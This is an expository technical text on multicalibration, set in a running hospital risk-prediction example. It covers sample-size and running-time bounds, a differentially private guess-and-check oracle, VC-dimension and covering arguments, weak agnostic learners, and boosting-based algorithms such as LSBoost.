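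The simplest remedy is to draw a new sample of patients after every correction. The predictor doesn't change between corrections, so the same sample can be used for all the checks between one correction and the next. Let β = αλγ be the smallest share of the population a category can have. Estimating every category's rate to within a constant fraction of α takes on the order of log|C|/(α²β) patients. There can be on the order of 1/(α²β) corrections, so the total is on the order of log|C|/(α⁴β²) patients.

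A larger union bound, over every predictor the algorithm could reach, would not reduce the sample size. If the hospital rounds each shift to a finite grid, it can describe a correction by a group, an interval and a shift, so the algorithm can reach only finitely many predictors. But the logarithm of their number is roughly the number of corrections times log|C|, so a sample large enough for all of them would be as large as all the fresh samples together. Gopalan and colleagues face the same difficulty in their later algorithm and name the same two options of drawing fresh samples in each iteration or searching for violations under differential privacy.

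### The guess-and-check oracle

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues reuse one sample by limiting how much the algorithm learns from it. They place a subroutine, the guess-and-check oracle, between the algorithm and the patients' outcomes. For each category, the algorithm submits its current average prediction as a guess. The oracle responds in one of these ways:

- If the guess is within α/2 of the true rate, it returns only a check mark, with no number.
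- If the guess is off by more than α, it returns an estimate of the rate that is accurate to within α/4.
- If the gap lies between α/2 and α, it may do either.

These rules suffice to bound the number of corrections. A correction happens only when the gap is at least α/2, and once every category has a check mark, every large category is accurate to within α.

The oracle adds random noise when it compares the guess with the sample and when it returns a number. The noise makes the oracle differentially private, so replacing one patient's record barely changes the probability of any response. This protects against the coin-flip problem because responses that hardly depend on any one patient cannot reveal much about which patients are in the sample. Researchers showed in 2015 and 2016 that if private answers are accurate on the sample, they are also accurate on the population, even when each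 question depends on earlier answers. In the coin-flip example with α = 0.1, the hospital would submit a guess of 50% for each attribute and receive a check mark nearly every time. It would not learn which value was "unlucky", so it could not build the misleading group.

The sample needed for privacy grows with the square root of the number of numerical answers, but only with the logarithm of the total number of questions. Questions answered with just a check mark therefore add little to the required sample size. This suits the algorithm, which may check trillions of categories but corrects few of them.

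The table compares resource requirements. The formulas omit constants and logarithmic factors, including log|C|, and the last column uses α = λ = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, so β = 0.0005.

| How the hospital answers the questions | Labelled patients | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One sample, if all questions were known in advance | 1/(α²β) | 200,000 |
| One sample, through the private oracle | 1/(α^2.5 β^1.5) | 28 million |
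| A fresh sample after every correction | 1/(α⁴β²) | 40 billion |

Using privacy thus multiplies the ideal sample size by √(1/(αβ)), or about 140, while drawing fresh samples multiplies it by 200,000. These are worst-case upper bounds, and a hospital may need far fewer patients. Still, even 28 million times a logarithm is a lot of data for a predictor that is only guaranteed to be 0.2-multicalibrated at these settings.

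### The sample bound and its exponents

Substituting β = αλγ into the private bound gives the paper's Theorem 3.10. The algorithm succeeds with probability at least 1 − ξ from

$$n=O\!\left(\frac{\log\big(|C|/(\alpha\lambda\gamma\xi)\big)}{\alpha^{4}\,\lambda^{3/2}\,\gamma^{3/2}}\right)$$

labelled patients. With λ = α, this is about log|C|/(α^5.5 γ^1.5). Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Multicalibration*, the conference version of the paper, give the same exponents and state the guarantee as 2α.

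The longer version is inconsistent about these numbers. Its introduction compares the result with a naive bound of log|C|/(α⁶γ⁶), which assumes a coarser check and is not the table's bound for fresh samples. The text introducing Algorithm 3.2 gives the sample size as 1/(α^2.5 γ^1.5), which is too small by a factor of α³. This is the private bound with γ in place of β, but β is α²γ when λ = α. The formal theorem, the result stated in the introduction and the conference version all give exponents of 5.5 for α and 1.5 for γ.

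In the averaged measure, the bound becomes roughly ε^−7, according to *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration*. A later section explains how newer algorithms reach ε^−3, the best possible rate.

### Running time

The paper bounds the running time by |C| · t times a polynomial in 1/α, 1/λ and 1/γ, where t is the time it takes to test whether a patient belongs to a group. Each pass now checks up to |C|/λ categories and, as before, may find only one violation. With 63 million groups and 267,000 corrections, the algorithm could make about 170 trillion checks, a thousand times as many as for multiaccuracy.

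Each check also takes longer. The hospital no longer knows how large a category is, because membership depends on the current predictions. To estimate the size, it has to draw patient records, test whether each patient is in the group, and compute each patient's current prediction by applying all the corrections made so far. These records don't need outcomes, so they add to the running time but not to the number of labelled patients.

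This extra work is polynomial in 1/α, 1/λ and 1/γ, so the main obstacle is still the factor |C|, which comes from going through the list of groups.

### The size of the predictor

The correction loop also shows that a multicalibrated predictor can be small. As with multiaccuracy, the hospital scores a new patient by applying the stored corrections in order. Each correction now includes an interval, and its shift applies only if the patient's current prediction lies in that interval. At the end, the hospital looks up the rounded value for the interval containing the final prediction.

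The paper measures size by the number of logic gates in a circuit that computes the prediction. If a circuit of size s can test membership in any group, each correction adds about s gates, plus a few for the arithmetic. With λ proportional to α, there are O(1/(α⁴γ)) corrections, so the whole predictor has size

$$O\!\left(\frac{s}{\alpha^4\gamma}\right).$$

The bound again does not depend on the number of groups. If C contains every group defined by a combination of four attributes, 267,000 corrections need about a million attribute tests. A table of the true probabilities for 100 yes-or-no attributes would need 2^100 entries, or about 10^30.

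The proof can assume p\* is known, run the algorithm with exact rates, and count the corrections. This shows that a small predictor exists even if the hospital has no data. The sample bound concerns whether the hospital can find such a predictor.

*From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (Dwork, Lin and colleagues, 2023) describes multicalibration in a way that makes the result less surprising. It compares each patient's real outcome with a simulated one, drawn by tossing a coin with the predicted probability. The predictor is multicalibrated if, for every group, someone who sees only group membership, the prediction and the outcome can hardly tell the simulated outcomes from the real ones. A small predictor can pass such limited tests without reproducing p\*. The paper also proves a lower bound on the size of predictors, which a later section discusses.

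### Why correction does not hurt accuracy

A hospital that already has a single accurate score can correct it for millions of groups by starting the loop from that score instead of 1/2. By the proof above, every correction then reduces the mean squared distance between the predictions and the true probabilities, as long as the oracle's answers are accurate. Only the final rounding can increase this distance, by at most λ/2, which is 0.05 for λ = 0.1.

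Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove a more general statement, which applies to any multicalibrated predictor, however the hospital obtained it. Let y be an old score and x a new one that is calibrated on each level set of y. Consider the patients whose old score was v and whose new score is u. If x is exactly calibrated there, their average true probability is u, and the squared distance falls on average by

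$$\mathbb{E}\big[(v-p^*)^2-(u-p^*)^2\big]=v^2-u^2-2(v-u)\,u=(v-u)^2.$$

Each correction reduces the mean squared distance among the corrected patients by the square of the change in their score. In the four-cell example, the patients in A had a score of 0.7 and received new scores of 0.5 and 0.9. Both changes were 0.2, so the mean squared distance among these patients fell by 0.04.

With approximate calibration, some of the improvement may be lost. The paper's Lemma 5.2 states that

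$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-p^*)^2\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[(x-p^*)^2\big]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}\big[(x-y)^2\big]-(4\alpha+\lambda).$$

Multicalibration can make a score slightly less accurate, by at most 4α + λ, but only when it changes the score a little. A large change must make the score more accurate.

The hospital can use the lemma to compete with many scores at once. Let H be a collection of candidate predictors, such as several commercial risk scores. The hospital cuts each candidate's range into intervals of width λ and adds the patients in each interval to C as a group. A predictor that is multicalibrated on the enlarged collection satisfies the lemma for every candidate in H, including the best one. Taking λ = α and ignoring candidates' intervals with very few patients adds another α to the loss, so by the paper's Theorem 5.1, the mean squared distance of the new predictor exceeds that of the best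 candidate by less than 6α. The hospital doesn't need to know which candidate is best, and because the sample bound depends on the logarithm of the number of groups, a large H requires little extra data.

The guarantee is useful only when α is below about 0.04. At α = 0.1 the permitted loss is 0.6, while a constant prediction of 1/2 has a mean squared distance of at most 0.25. At α = λ = 0.01 the permitted loss is 0.06, but the bound on corrections is 10,000 times higher than at 0.1, and the bound on samples is about 300,000 times higher.

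### The width of the intervals

The hospital has to choose λ before it runs the algorithm. Wide intervals make the final scores coarser, since rounding may move a prediction by up to λ. Narrow intervals leave fewer patients in each category, so the estimates are noisier. Globus-Harris and Livni Navon (2026), in *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration*, describe this sensitivity to λ as a practical weakness of algorithms that check and repair level sets.

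They also point out that correction leaves less data for training, since in practice the hospital would train a score on some of its patients and correct it on the rest. They cite experiments by Hansen and colleagues in which models trained without this split, and adjusted only for ordinary calibration with methods such as isotonic regression, were better multicalibrated on some benchmark tasks than models that went through a separate correction step.

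Their own analysis concerns a method that Tax and colleagues proposed, which gives the next learner the previous round's prediction as an extra feature. If f is the current predictor, the next one is a(x, f(x)), where the learner chooses a to minimize squared error. Algorithm 3.2 makes corrections of the same form, because it shifts the current prediction u if the patient is in a certain group and u lies in a certain interval. A decision tree that can split on the patient's attributes and the previous prediction can learn such a rule without a list of categories.

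The strength of the guarantee depends on which functions the learner can express. If it can add a multiple of any group's membership function to the current prediction, the result is multiaccurate. If it can also restrict that change to predictions in a given interval, the result is multicalibrated after a single rounding at the end. Because the rounding comes after training, the hospital can choose its width then and try several values. Globus-Harris and Livni Navon prove that the final rounding is necessary in general, because without it the calibration error can be arbitrarily large.

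Standard check-and-repair algorithms need at least on the order of ε^−4 samples in the averaged measure, and the new analysis does not necessarily reduce the number of patients needed. A learner that can restrict its changes to narrow intervals is more complex, so it needs more data to avoid overfitting.

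## What a bounded VC dimension saves, and what it does not

For both correction loops, the number of labelled patients needed grows with log|C| and the running time grows with |C|. Both bounds are infinite for an infinite collection, such as all age intervals. But in a finite sample, many groups contain the same patients. For example, the intervals from 40 to 60 and from 40 to 60.5 contain the same sampled patients unless someone's age falls between 60 and 60.5.

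### Counting the splits of a sample

A group's split is the set of sampled patients who belong to it. A sample of 1,000 patients has 2^1000 subsets. If the patients all have different ages, an age interval can only contain a run of patients who are consecutive in age order, or no patients at all. There are 500,500 such runs, so age intervals produce 500,501 splits, including the empty set.

The Sauer–Shelah lemma gives a similar bound for every collection of VC dimension d. On n ≥ d patients, the number of splits is at most

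$$\sum_{i=0}^{d}\binom{n}{i}\;\le\;\Big(\frac{en}{d}\Big)^{d}.$$

For age intervals, where d = 2, the sum is 1 + 1,000 + 499,500 = 500,501, the same number as above. In general, the number of splits can double with each new patient only until n reaches d. After that, it grows no faster than a polynomial of degree d.

A collection of splits shatters a set of patients if it splits them in every possible way. The proof shows the slightly stronger result that any collection shatters at least as many sets as it has splits, counting the empty set. The argument is by induction. It sets one patient z aside and divides the splits into those that contain z and those that do not. By induction, each part shatters at least as many sets of the remaining patients as it has splits. A set S that both parts shatter is counted twice, but the whole collection then shatters both S and S together with z, so the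 total still holds. No shattered set has more than d members, so the number of splits is at most the number of sets of d or fewer patients, which is the sum in the formula.

### From splits to sample bounds

Suppose a hospital wants to estimate the bias E[g(X)(Y − p(X))] of a fixed predictor for every group at once. A union bound over infinitely many groups is impossible. The standard argument, which goes back to Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971), works with splits instead:

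1. Imagine a second sample of n patients. If the first sample's estimate for some group is off by more than ε, the second sample's estimate for that group is probably within ε/2 of the truth, so the two estimates differ by more than ε/2.
2. Pair up the patients in the two samples and toss a coin for each pair to decide whether they trade places. This changes no probabilities, because all the patients come from the same population.
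3. Once the 2n patients are fixed, two groups with the same split give the same two estimates however the coins fall. The union bound therefore needs to cover only the splits, and Hoeffding's inequality handles each one.

For n ≥ 8/ε², the result is

$$\Pr\big[\text{some group's estimate is off by more than }\varepsilon\big]\;\le\;4\Big(\frac{2en}{d}\Big)^{d}e^{-n\varepsilon^2/32}.$$

The first factor grows polynomially in n and the second shrinks exponentially, so a sample of order d·log(1/ε)/ε² is enough. The dimension d replaces log|C|. The constants are loose. For d = 10, ε = 0.1 and 95% confidence, the formula gives a sample of about 408,000 patients. Finer arguments remove the logarithm, reducing the sample to order d/ε².

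Multicalibration also tests the members of a group whose scores lie in a given interval. Hu, Peale and Reingold (2022), in *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability*, observe that for a fixed predictor these extra tests raise the dimension d by at most 1. Suppose the groups, once cut down to score intervals, shatter m patients. Some cut-down group contains all m, so their scores lie in the same interval, and every non-empty subset of them must come from an original group cut by that interval. The subsets that contain one particular patient are all non-empty, so the original groups must split the other m − 1 patients in every possible way, which gives m − 1 ≤ d.

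As with finite collections, multicalibration needs more data mainly because the questions depend on earlier answers. Hu and colleagues run the fixed-step loop with a fresh sample in each of up to 25/ε² rounds, which takes d/ε⁴ patients, ignoring logarithmic factors. They measure error as the largest bias in any single category, not the sum over scores. To bound the sum by ε with 1/ε intervals, they would need to keep each category's bias below ε², which raises the sample size to about d/ε⁸.

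### A finite list that stands in for the collection

The hospital can also replace C with a finite list before it looks at any outcomes:

1. Draw n patient records without outcomes.
2. For each split that C makes on these records, keep one group that makes it.
3. Run an algorithm for listed groups on the groups kept, using labelled patients.

The method works because two groups with the same split agree on every sampled patient. If two groups disagree on more than a fraction ρ of the population, the probability that n records include no patient on whom they disagree is at most (1 − ρ)^n. By a theorem of Haussler and Welzl (1987), a sample of order d·log(1/ρ)/ρ is likely to include a patient from the disagreement of every such pair at once. Each group in C then differs from some group on the list on at most a fraction ρ of patients, which makes the list a cover of C.

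Replacing a group with its stand-in changes its total bias by at most ρ, because no prediction is off by more than 1. This holds for every predictor, including those the algorithm has not built yet, so the hospital only has to make the list once. For ordinary multicalibration, ρ = ε/2 is enough and takes about d/ε records. For swap multicalibration, the changes at about 1/ε scores add up, so ρ must be of order ε², which takes about d/ε² records. Okoroafor analyses this version and obtains a cover of (d/ε)^O(d) groups.

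The logarithm of that number is of order d·log(d/ε), so any sample bound that depends on log|C| becomes one that depends on d. Noarov and Roth use this to extend their rate for listed groups to infinite collections, as a later section explains.

The hospital still has to find the splits. It can add the records one at a time and test, for each existing split, whether some group makes that split and includes the new patient, and whether some group makes it and leaves the new patient out. The lemma limits the number of splits at every stage, so this takes at most 2n(en/d)^d tests. For a fixed d, this is polynomial in n, and the whole method runs in polynomial time if each test is fast. The running time grows exponentially with d.

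If d = 10 and ε = 0.1, then d/ε² = 1,000. The lemma allows up to (100e)^10 splits of 1,000 records, or about 2 × 10^24, a number whose natural logarithm is only about 56. By the formula for checking a fixed predictor for multiaccuracy, about 12,000 labelled patients are enough to check that many groups to within 0.1 with 95% confidence, compared with about 740 for a single group. But a computer that checked a billion groups per second would need about 70 million years for one pass. The constants in the covering theorem require more than 1,000 records, which increases the running time far more than the sample size. With 100,000 records, the bound on the number of splits rises to 2 × 10^44, while its logarithm rises only to 102.

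The number of samples is therefore polynomial in the VC dimension, but the running time is polynomial only given an algorithm that can search C without listing it. A weak agnostic learner for C is one such algorithm, and Gopalan and colleagues note that it is both necessary and sufficient for learning multicalibrated predictors.

A cleverer list would not remove the need for a search. Suppose there are 100 equally common types of patient and C contains every set of types, so d = 100. C then has about 1.3 × 10^30 groups, and only about 79 million of them differ from a given group on five types or fewer. Any list that comes within 5% of every group therefore has more than 10^22 entries. Yet we can find the group with the largest positive bias in 100 steps, by including each type whose average error is positive and leaving out the rest. A large VC dimension therefore does not by itself make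 the search hard.

### Estimating the error of many predictors at once

Suppose a regulator wants to estimate the multicalibration error of a score that someone else trained, and the score takes m values. The error of one group is a sum of m absolute values, which equals the largest of the 2^m sums given by choosing a plus or minus sign for each term. A union bound over groups and sign choices adds only about m to the logarithm. Okoroafor shows that a sample of order (d + m)/ε² is enough, up to logarithms, to estimate the error to within ε. For the swap error, each value has its own worst group, and the bound rises to md/ε². With d = m = 10 and ε = 0.1, the two bounds are 2,000 and 10,000 patients, ignoring constants and logarithms. The lower bound for the ordinary error is of order √d/ε², so the exact dependence on d is open.

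Shabat, Cohen and Mansour (2020), in *Sample Complexity of Uniform Convergence for Multicalibration*, ask for more. They want one sample on which the estimated error is close to the true error for every predictor in a class H simultaneously, a property known as uniform convergence. They consider categories that hold at least a fraction ψ of a group with share at least γ. For a finite class and intervals of width λ, estimating the average bias within every such category to within α, with probability at least 1 − ξ, takes

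$$n=O\!\left(\frac{\log\big(|C|\,|H|/(\xi\lambda)\big)}{\alpha^2\,\gamma\,\psi}\right)$$

labelled patients. With α = 0.1, γ = 0.05 and ψ = 0.01, the factor 1/(α²γψ) is 200,000. This is the same figure as for one sample when all the questions are known in advance. If a hospital compares 1,000 commercial scores on 63 million groups, with λ = 0.1 and 95% confidence, the logarithm is about 30. For a single score it would be about 23.

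For infinite classes of predictors with finitely many possible scores, Shabat and colleagues replace log|H| with the graph dimension of H. This is the size of the largest set of patients, each with a reference score, such that for every subset some predictor in H matches the reference scores on exactly that subset. Their bound then has 1/ψ² in place of 1/ψ. They also prove a lower bound of order log(1/ξ)/(α²γψ), which shows that the dependence on α, γ and ψ is tight for finite classes. The lower bound does not include |C| or any measure of H, so it does not show how the sample must grow with either. According to *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration*, a 2022 refinement showed that such guarantees often follow from rewriting standard bounds for empirical risk minimization, and applied this to several kinds of model using VC dimension and related measures.

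Unlike learning bounds, these results concern the accuracy of an estimate and do not guarantee that H contains a good predictor. If all 1,000 commercial scores are badly calibrated at the north clinic, the sample will reliably show this but will not produce a better score.

Learning is also possible without uniform convergence. The class of all predictors contains one that gives each sampled patient their own recorded outcome as a score and everyone else 0.9. Its error on the sample is zero, but its true error is large if few people fall ill. Such a predictor exists for every sample that leaves out most of the population, so uniform convergence fails for this class. The correction loop still succeeds because it can reach only a limited set of predictors.

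Shabat and colleagues present their bound as an improvement on the one by Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, but the older bound also covers the samples needed to find a predictor with small error. The new bound is useful to someone who already has a class of candidate predictors and wants to choose among them by any criterion, such as the highest accuracy with multicalibration error below a legal limit.

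### Where the VC dimension is not the exact measure

Some collections contain functions that assign graded membership, such as a weight between 0 and 1 for how frail a patient is. Hu and colleagues measure these collections with the fat-shattering dimension, which counts only splits with a clear margin. A collection shatters a set of patients at width w if each patient has a threshold such that, for every subset, some function in the collection is at least w above the threshold for patients in the subset and at least w below it for the others. Let fat(w) be the size of the largest such set. If every function in a collection takes values between 0 and 0.01, the collection contributes at most 0.01 to the multiaccuracy error. Its fat(w) is zero for every w above 0.005, even if the functions can separate patients in every possible way by smaller margins.

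Their result concerns outcome indistinguishability, the framework behind the comparison of real and simulated outcomes in the previous section. In its simplest form, where a test sees only the patient and the outcome, this is multiaccuracy with weights between −1 and 1. If nothing is known about the distribution of patients or their true probabilities, the number of samples n needed for error ε with probability at least 1 − ξ satisfies

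$$\tfrac18\,\mathrm{fat}(12\varepsilon)+\log_2(1-\xi)\;\le\;n\;\le\;O\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{fat}(\varepsilon/25)\,\log^2(2/\varepsilon)+\log(2/\xi)}{\varepsilon^4}\right).$$

For ordinary groups, where membership is 0 or 1, fat(w) equals d for every w up to 1/2, so the lower bound is about d/8 whenever ε ≤ 1/24. Both bounds are looser in ε than the tight rate for multiaccuracy, which is about d/ε². The characterization extends to multicalibration with some modifications.

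The VC dimension can also overstate the difficulty when the hospital has prior knowledge. If it knows that 99% of its patients belong to three types, eight groups are enough to represent any collection to within 1%, however large d is. Knowledge about the outcomes can help even more. Suppose the hospital knows that no patient at the north clinic ever has the adverse event, but knows nothing about the south clinic, which is equally large. If C contains every set of north clinic patients, the hospital needs no data, because a score of 0 is already right for all of them, but if C contains every set of south clinic patients, it has to learn nearly every individual probability there. The two collections have the same VC dimension, and no measure of C alone can distinguish the two cases.

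When the distribution of patients is known and the true probabilities belong to a known class P, Hu and colleagues bound the number of samples needed in terms of both C and P. Let the distance between two predictors p₁ and p₂ be the largest value of |E[g(X)(p₁(X) − p₂(X))]| over the groups g in C. Let N(r) be the smallest number of predictors in P such that every member of P is within distance r of one of them. The logarithm of N(r) is called the metric entropy of P. The number of samples needed is at least log₂ N(2ε) + log₂(1 − ξ) and at most of order log N(ε/32)/ε⁴ + log(2/ξ)/ε².

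The lower bound follows from a counting argument. If the n patients in the sample are fixed, there are at most 2^n possible combinations of outcomes, so a deterministic learner has at most 2^n possible outputs. No output can be within ε of two predictors more than 2ε apart, and P contains at least N(2ε) predictors that far from one another. A learner that usually succeeds therefore needs 2^n to be at least about N(2ε).

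For the upper bound, Hu and colleagues list representative groups, estimate the outcomes in each, and pick a predictor in P whose averages match these estimates. The more obvious method, listing representative predictors and choosing the one that fits the sample best, can need far more data than the metric entropy suggests. The two bounds use different covers, one of predictors and one of groups. Comparing the bounds shows that the logarithms of the covers' sizes agree up to a factor of order 1/ε² and a change in scale. This result is a variant of a conjecture in convex geometry that Pietsch proposed in 1972.

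Even this measure fails when P may not contain the true probabilities and the learner only has to come within ε of the best predictor in P. Removing groups from C can then increase the number of samples needed, because the best predictor in P may have a much smaller error and the learner has to come close to that smaller error. For an unknown distribution and a restricted class P, Hu and colleagues leave the characterization open. They give an upper bound based on the smaller of the fat-shattering dimensions of C and P, but in the example of the two clinics both can be infinite when the hospital needs no data.

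## Finding a violated group with a learning algorithm

Between corrections, the loops need only a group whose predictions are off, or evidence that no such group exists. For some collections of groups, a learning algorithm can provide this without checking each group in turn.

### The search as a classification problem

Consider the patients whose current score is 0.3. Give each of them a weight equal to the outcome minus the score, so that a patient who fell ill has weight 0.7 and one who stayed well has weight −0.3. The sum of the weights over a group's members is the group's total bias at this score. A weighted ERM oracle finds the group with the largest sum. It takes a list of records x₁, ..., xₙ with positive or negative weights w₁, ..., wₙ and returns a group g in C that maximizes

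$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,g(x_i).$$

ERM stands for empirical risk minimization, which means choosing the rule that makes the least costly mistakes on a sample. The name fits because, for every group g,

$$\sum_i w_i\,g(x_i)=\sum_{i:\,w_i>0}w_i\;-\;\sum_i |w_i|\cdot\mathbf{1}\{g(x_i)\neq \mathbf{1}\{w_i>0\}\}.$$

The first term on the right does not depend on g, and the second is the weighted error from using g to predict who fell ill. Leaving out an ill patient has weight 0.7, and including a healthy one has weight 0.3. The group with the largest bias is therefore the one that predicts illness with the lowest weighted error.

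Suppose 1,000 patients have a score of 0.3 and 300 of them fell ill. A group contains 200 of these patients, of whom 100 fell ill, so its total bias is 100 × 0.7 − 100 × 0.3 = 40. If we treat the group as a classifier that predicts illness for its members, it misses 200 ill patients and includes 100 healthy ones, for a weighted error of 200 × 0.7 + 100 × 0.3 = 170. Predicting that no one is ill has a weighted error of 300 × 0.7 = 210, and the difference is again 40. A second call to the learning algorithm with all the signs reversed finds the group whose scores are too high by the largest total.

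### The weak agnostic learner

For many collections, finding the best group is hard, so Hébert-Johnson and colleagues require only a weak agnostic learner. Let each group be represented by a function c that equals 1 for members and −1 for everyone else, and let each patient have a label y between −1 and 1. The correlation between c and the labels is E[c(X)y]. If some group in C has a correlation above ρ with the labels, a (ρ, τ)-weak agnostic learner for C, with ρ ≥ τ > 0, returns a function h, with values between −1 and 1, whose correlation with the labels is above τ.

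"Agnostic" means that the labels can be arbitrary and need not come from any group in C. "Weak" means that τ may be much smaller than ρ. The function h need not be a group in C, and could be a small decision tree or a weighted sum of attributes. If no group has a correlation above ρ, the learner may return anything, so the hospital has to test h on patients who were not in the learner's training data.

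An ERM oracle is a weak agnostic learner with τ only slightly below ρ if the sample is large enough that the best group on the sample is nearly the best in the population.

### From a violated group to a correlated function

The 2018 reduction (Theorem 4.2 of the paper) replaces the pass through the list in Algorithm 3.2. As before, β = αλγ is the smallest share of the population that a category must have to be checked. For each interval of scores, the algorithm does the following:

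1. Skip the interval if fewer than a fraction β of the patients have scores in it, since it then contains no category large enough to check.
2. Compare the average score of the patients in the interval with their rate of illness, and shift all their scores if the two differ.
3. Label each of these patients with half the residual, (Y − p(X))/2, and label everyone else 0.
4. Call the weak learner on these labels, and again with the signs reversed.
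5. If the learner returns a function h that correlates with the labels, add η·h(x) to the score of each patient in the interval, where η is a small step size, and clip the results to the range from 0 to 1.

The second step makes a violated group visible to the learner. Let V be the patients in the interval and S those who also belong to a group with function c. Members count with +1 and the other patients in V with −1, so the group's correlation with the labels is

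$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}_S\,(Y-p)\big]-\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}_{V\setminus S}\,(Y-p)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}_S\,(Y-p)\big]-\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}_V\,(Y-p)\big].$$

The last term is close to zero after the second step. If the scores in S are too low by at least α on average, and S contains at least a fraction β of the patients, the correlation is at least about αβ. A learner with ρ = αβ/2 = α²λγ/2 must then respond, even after allowing for sampling error.

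### Why a step along any such function helps

The proof again tracks the mean squared distance to the true probabilities. Suppose h has a correlation of at least τ with the labels. The labels are half the residuals, so E[**1**_V h(X)(p\*(X) − p(X))] is at least 2τ. If w is the share of patients in the interval, a step of size η lowers the squared distance by

$$2\eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}_V\,h\,(p^*-p)\big]-\eta^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}_V\,h^2\big]\;\ge\;4\eta\tau-\eta^2 w.$$

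With η = 2τ/w, the right-hand side is 4τ²/w, which is at least 4τ². The calculation uses only the correlation and the bound |h| ≤ 1, so it holds whether or not h describes a group that anyone cares about.

In the example with groups A and B, the multiaccurate predictor gave a score of 0.7 both to the patients in A only, whose true rate is 0.5, and to those in both groups, whose true rate is 0.9. Suppose the learner returns a function equal to −0.2 for the patients in A only and 0.6 for those in both. This function is not a group, and its values differ in size between the two cells although the errors there are the same size. The best step along it, η = 0.4, changes the scores to 0.62 and 0.94. The second score is then slightly too high, but the mean squared distance over all patients falls by 0.016. If the learner had returned group B, the best step would have set both scores to their true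 rates and lowered the distance by 0.02.

The distance starts at no more than 1/4, so there are at most 1/(16τ²) steps of this kind, ignoring sampling error. Before each step the algorithm may call the learner twice for every interval, for a total on the order of 1/(λτ²) calls. The theorem requires τ to be polynomial in α, λ and γ, so the number of calls is polynomial in 1/α, 1/λ and 1/γ and does not depend on |C|. If the learner runs in time polynomial in log|C|, so does the whole algorithm. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also proved the converse, that an algorithm for multicalibration yields a weak agnostic learner. The next section uses this result.

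The polynomials are large. For α = λ = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, ρ is 0.000025. Even with an ideal learner for which τ is close to ρ, the bound is about 100 million steps, compared with 267,000 when the hospital goes through a list. It is worse because h may spread its small correlation over the whole interval, whereas the loop over a list changes only the members of a violated group. The proof also requires a fresh sample for each step, of order log|C|/(β²τ²). Here that is about 6 quadrillion patients per step, before multiplying by the logarithm. The paper does not optimize these quantities. The theorem shows that the running time need not grow with the number of groups, but the hospital could not run the algorithm with these settings.

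### Splitting and merging

Boosting, the method used in Multiaccuracy Boost, combines many weak prediction rules into an accurate one. The reduction above is a boosting algorithm that computes the errors inside one level set at a time.

*Multicalibrated Partitions for Importance Weights* (Gopalan, Reingold and colleagues, 2021) applies a different form of boosting, based on a 2002 method by Mansour and McAllester, to importance weights. These weights measure how much more common a record is in one population than in another, for example among this month's patients compared with last year's. The algorithm uses a weak agnostic learner for C to divide the population into disjoint parts, each with one weight that is right on average for the members of every group who fall in that part. The number of parts does not depend on C.

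Mansour and McAllester's method builds a branching program, which is a decision tree whose branches can rejoin. The *Omnipredictors* algorithm for learning multicalibrated predictors also splits and merges. In each round, it splits a part when the learner finds a function that separates the part's high-risk members from its low-risk ones, then merges parts whose rates of illness are nearly equal. Without merging, 20 rounds that split every part would produce more than a million parts, most of them too small for the algorithm to estimate their rates. Merging parts whose rates lie in the same interval of width δ keeps the number of parts to about 1/δ.

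Splitting a part into pieces with shares a and b, whose rates differ by Δ, lowers the mean squared distance by abΔ²/(a + b). In the example, splitting the patients with score 0.7 by membership in B gives two pieces of share 1/4 whose rates differ by 0.4, which lowers the distance by 0.02. Merging rates within an interval of width δ raises the distance by at most δ²/4. The algorithm therefore makes progress as long as δ is small enough that merging raises the distance by less than splitting lowers it.

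### Boosting with ordinary regression

The simplest version uses the kind of regression that statistical software already provides. *Multicalibration as Boosting for Regression* (Globus-Harris, Harrison and colleagues, 2023) replaces the weak learner with a squared-error regression oracle. Given a set of patients, the oracle returns the function in a class H with the smallest mean squared error on them. H must be closed under rescaling and shifting, meaning that if it contains h, it also contains ah + b for all numbers a and b. If H consists of all linear functions of the attributes, the regression has a closed-form solution.

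The LSBoost algorithm keeps the scores on an evenly spaced grid. In each round, it fits a regression for each score v, using only the patients who currently have that score, and replaces v with the fitted function's predictions. It then rounds the scores back to the grid and repeats until the total squared error stops falling noticeably.

The algorithm works because a calibrated predictor is multicalibrated on H exactly when no function in H improves on its constant score in any level set. Suppose E[h(X)(Y − v)] = α among patients with score v, so that h correlates with the errors there. Then v + ηh(x), with a suitable η, has a squared error lower than that of v by at least α²/E[h²]. Conversely, if the predictor is calibrated and some h in H has a squared error lower than that of the constant v by α, then h correlates with the errors by at least α/2. The hospital can therefore check for multicalibration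 by running a regression in each level set and seeing whether the error falls below that of the constant score.

LSBoost bounds an average of squared biases over the level sets. Keeping this average below ε² is enough for an averaged error of ε on groups, and it takes a grid with spacing ε²/2 and at most 2/ε² rounds. For ε = 0.05, there are 801 possible scores and at most 800 rounds, so the algorithm runs at most 640,800 regressions. The regressions within a round can run in parallel. These guarantees hold on the data the algorithm uses. For them to hold on new patients, the sample size must grow linearly with the pseudodimension of H, a version of the VC dimension for functions with numerical values.

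The paper also gives the exact condition under which multicalibration on H guarantees the smallest possible squared error. On every subset of patients where the true probabilities predict outcomes better than the best constant does, some function in H must also predict better than that constant. If this condition fails, some multicalibrated predictor has a larger error. It fails in the earlier example where the rate was 1 for patients in both A and B or in neither and 0 for the rest, because no function built from A alone or B alone predicts better than the constant 0.5.

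The same scheme extends to other kinds of prediction. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) replaces the residual with the derivative of the loss the predictor should minimize, so it works for squared, logistic and exponential losses and for predicting quantiles. A hospital could use it to predict a length of stay that 90% of patients in every group will not exceed.

### Collections with a fast learner

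The oracle can check every group when the collection is small, and faster methods exist when the groups depend on only a few attributes. For example, each group might consist of patients aged between a and b with blood pressure between c and d. With 1,000 patients, there are 500,500 age ranges to try. For each one, the oracle can find the best blood pressure range in a single pass through the patients in order of blood pressure. This takes about 500 million steps in total, which a computer can do in seconds. Adding a third attribute with its own range raises the total to about 250 trillion steps. The time is polynomial in the number of patients for any fixed number of attributes, but each new attribute multiplies it by about 500,000 in this example.

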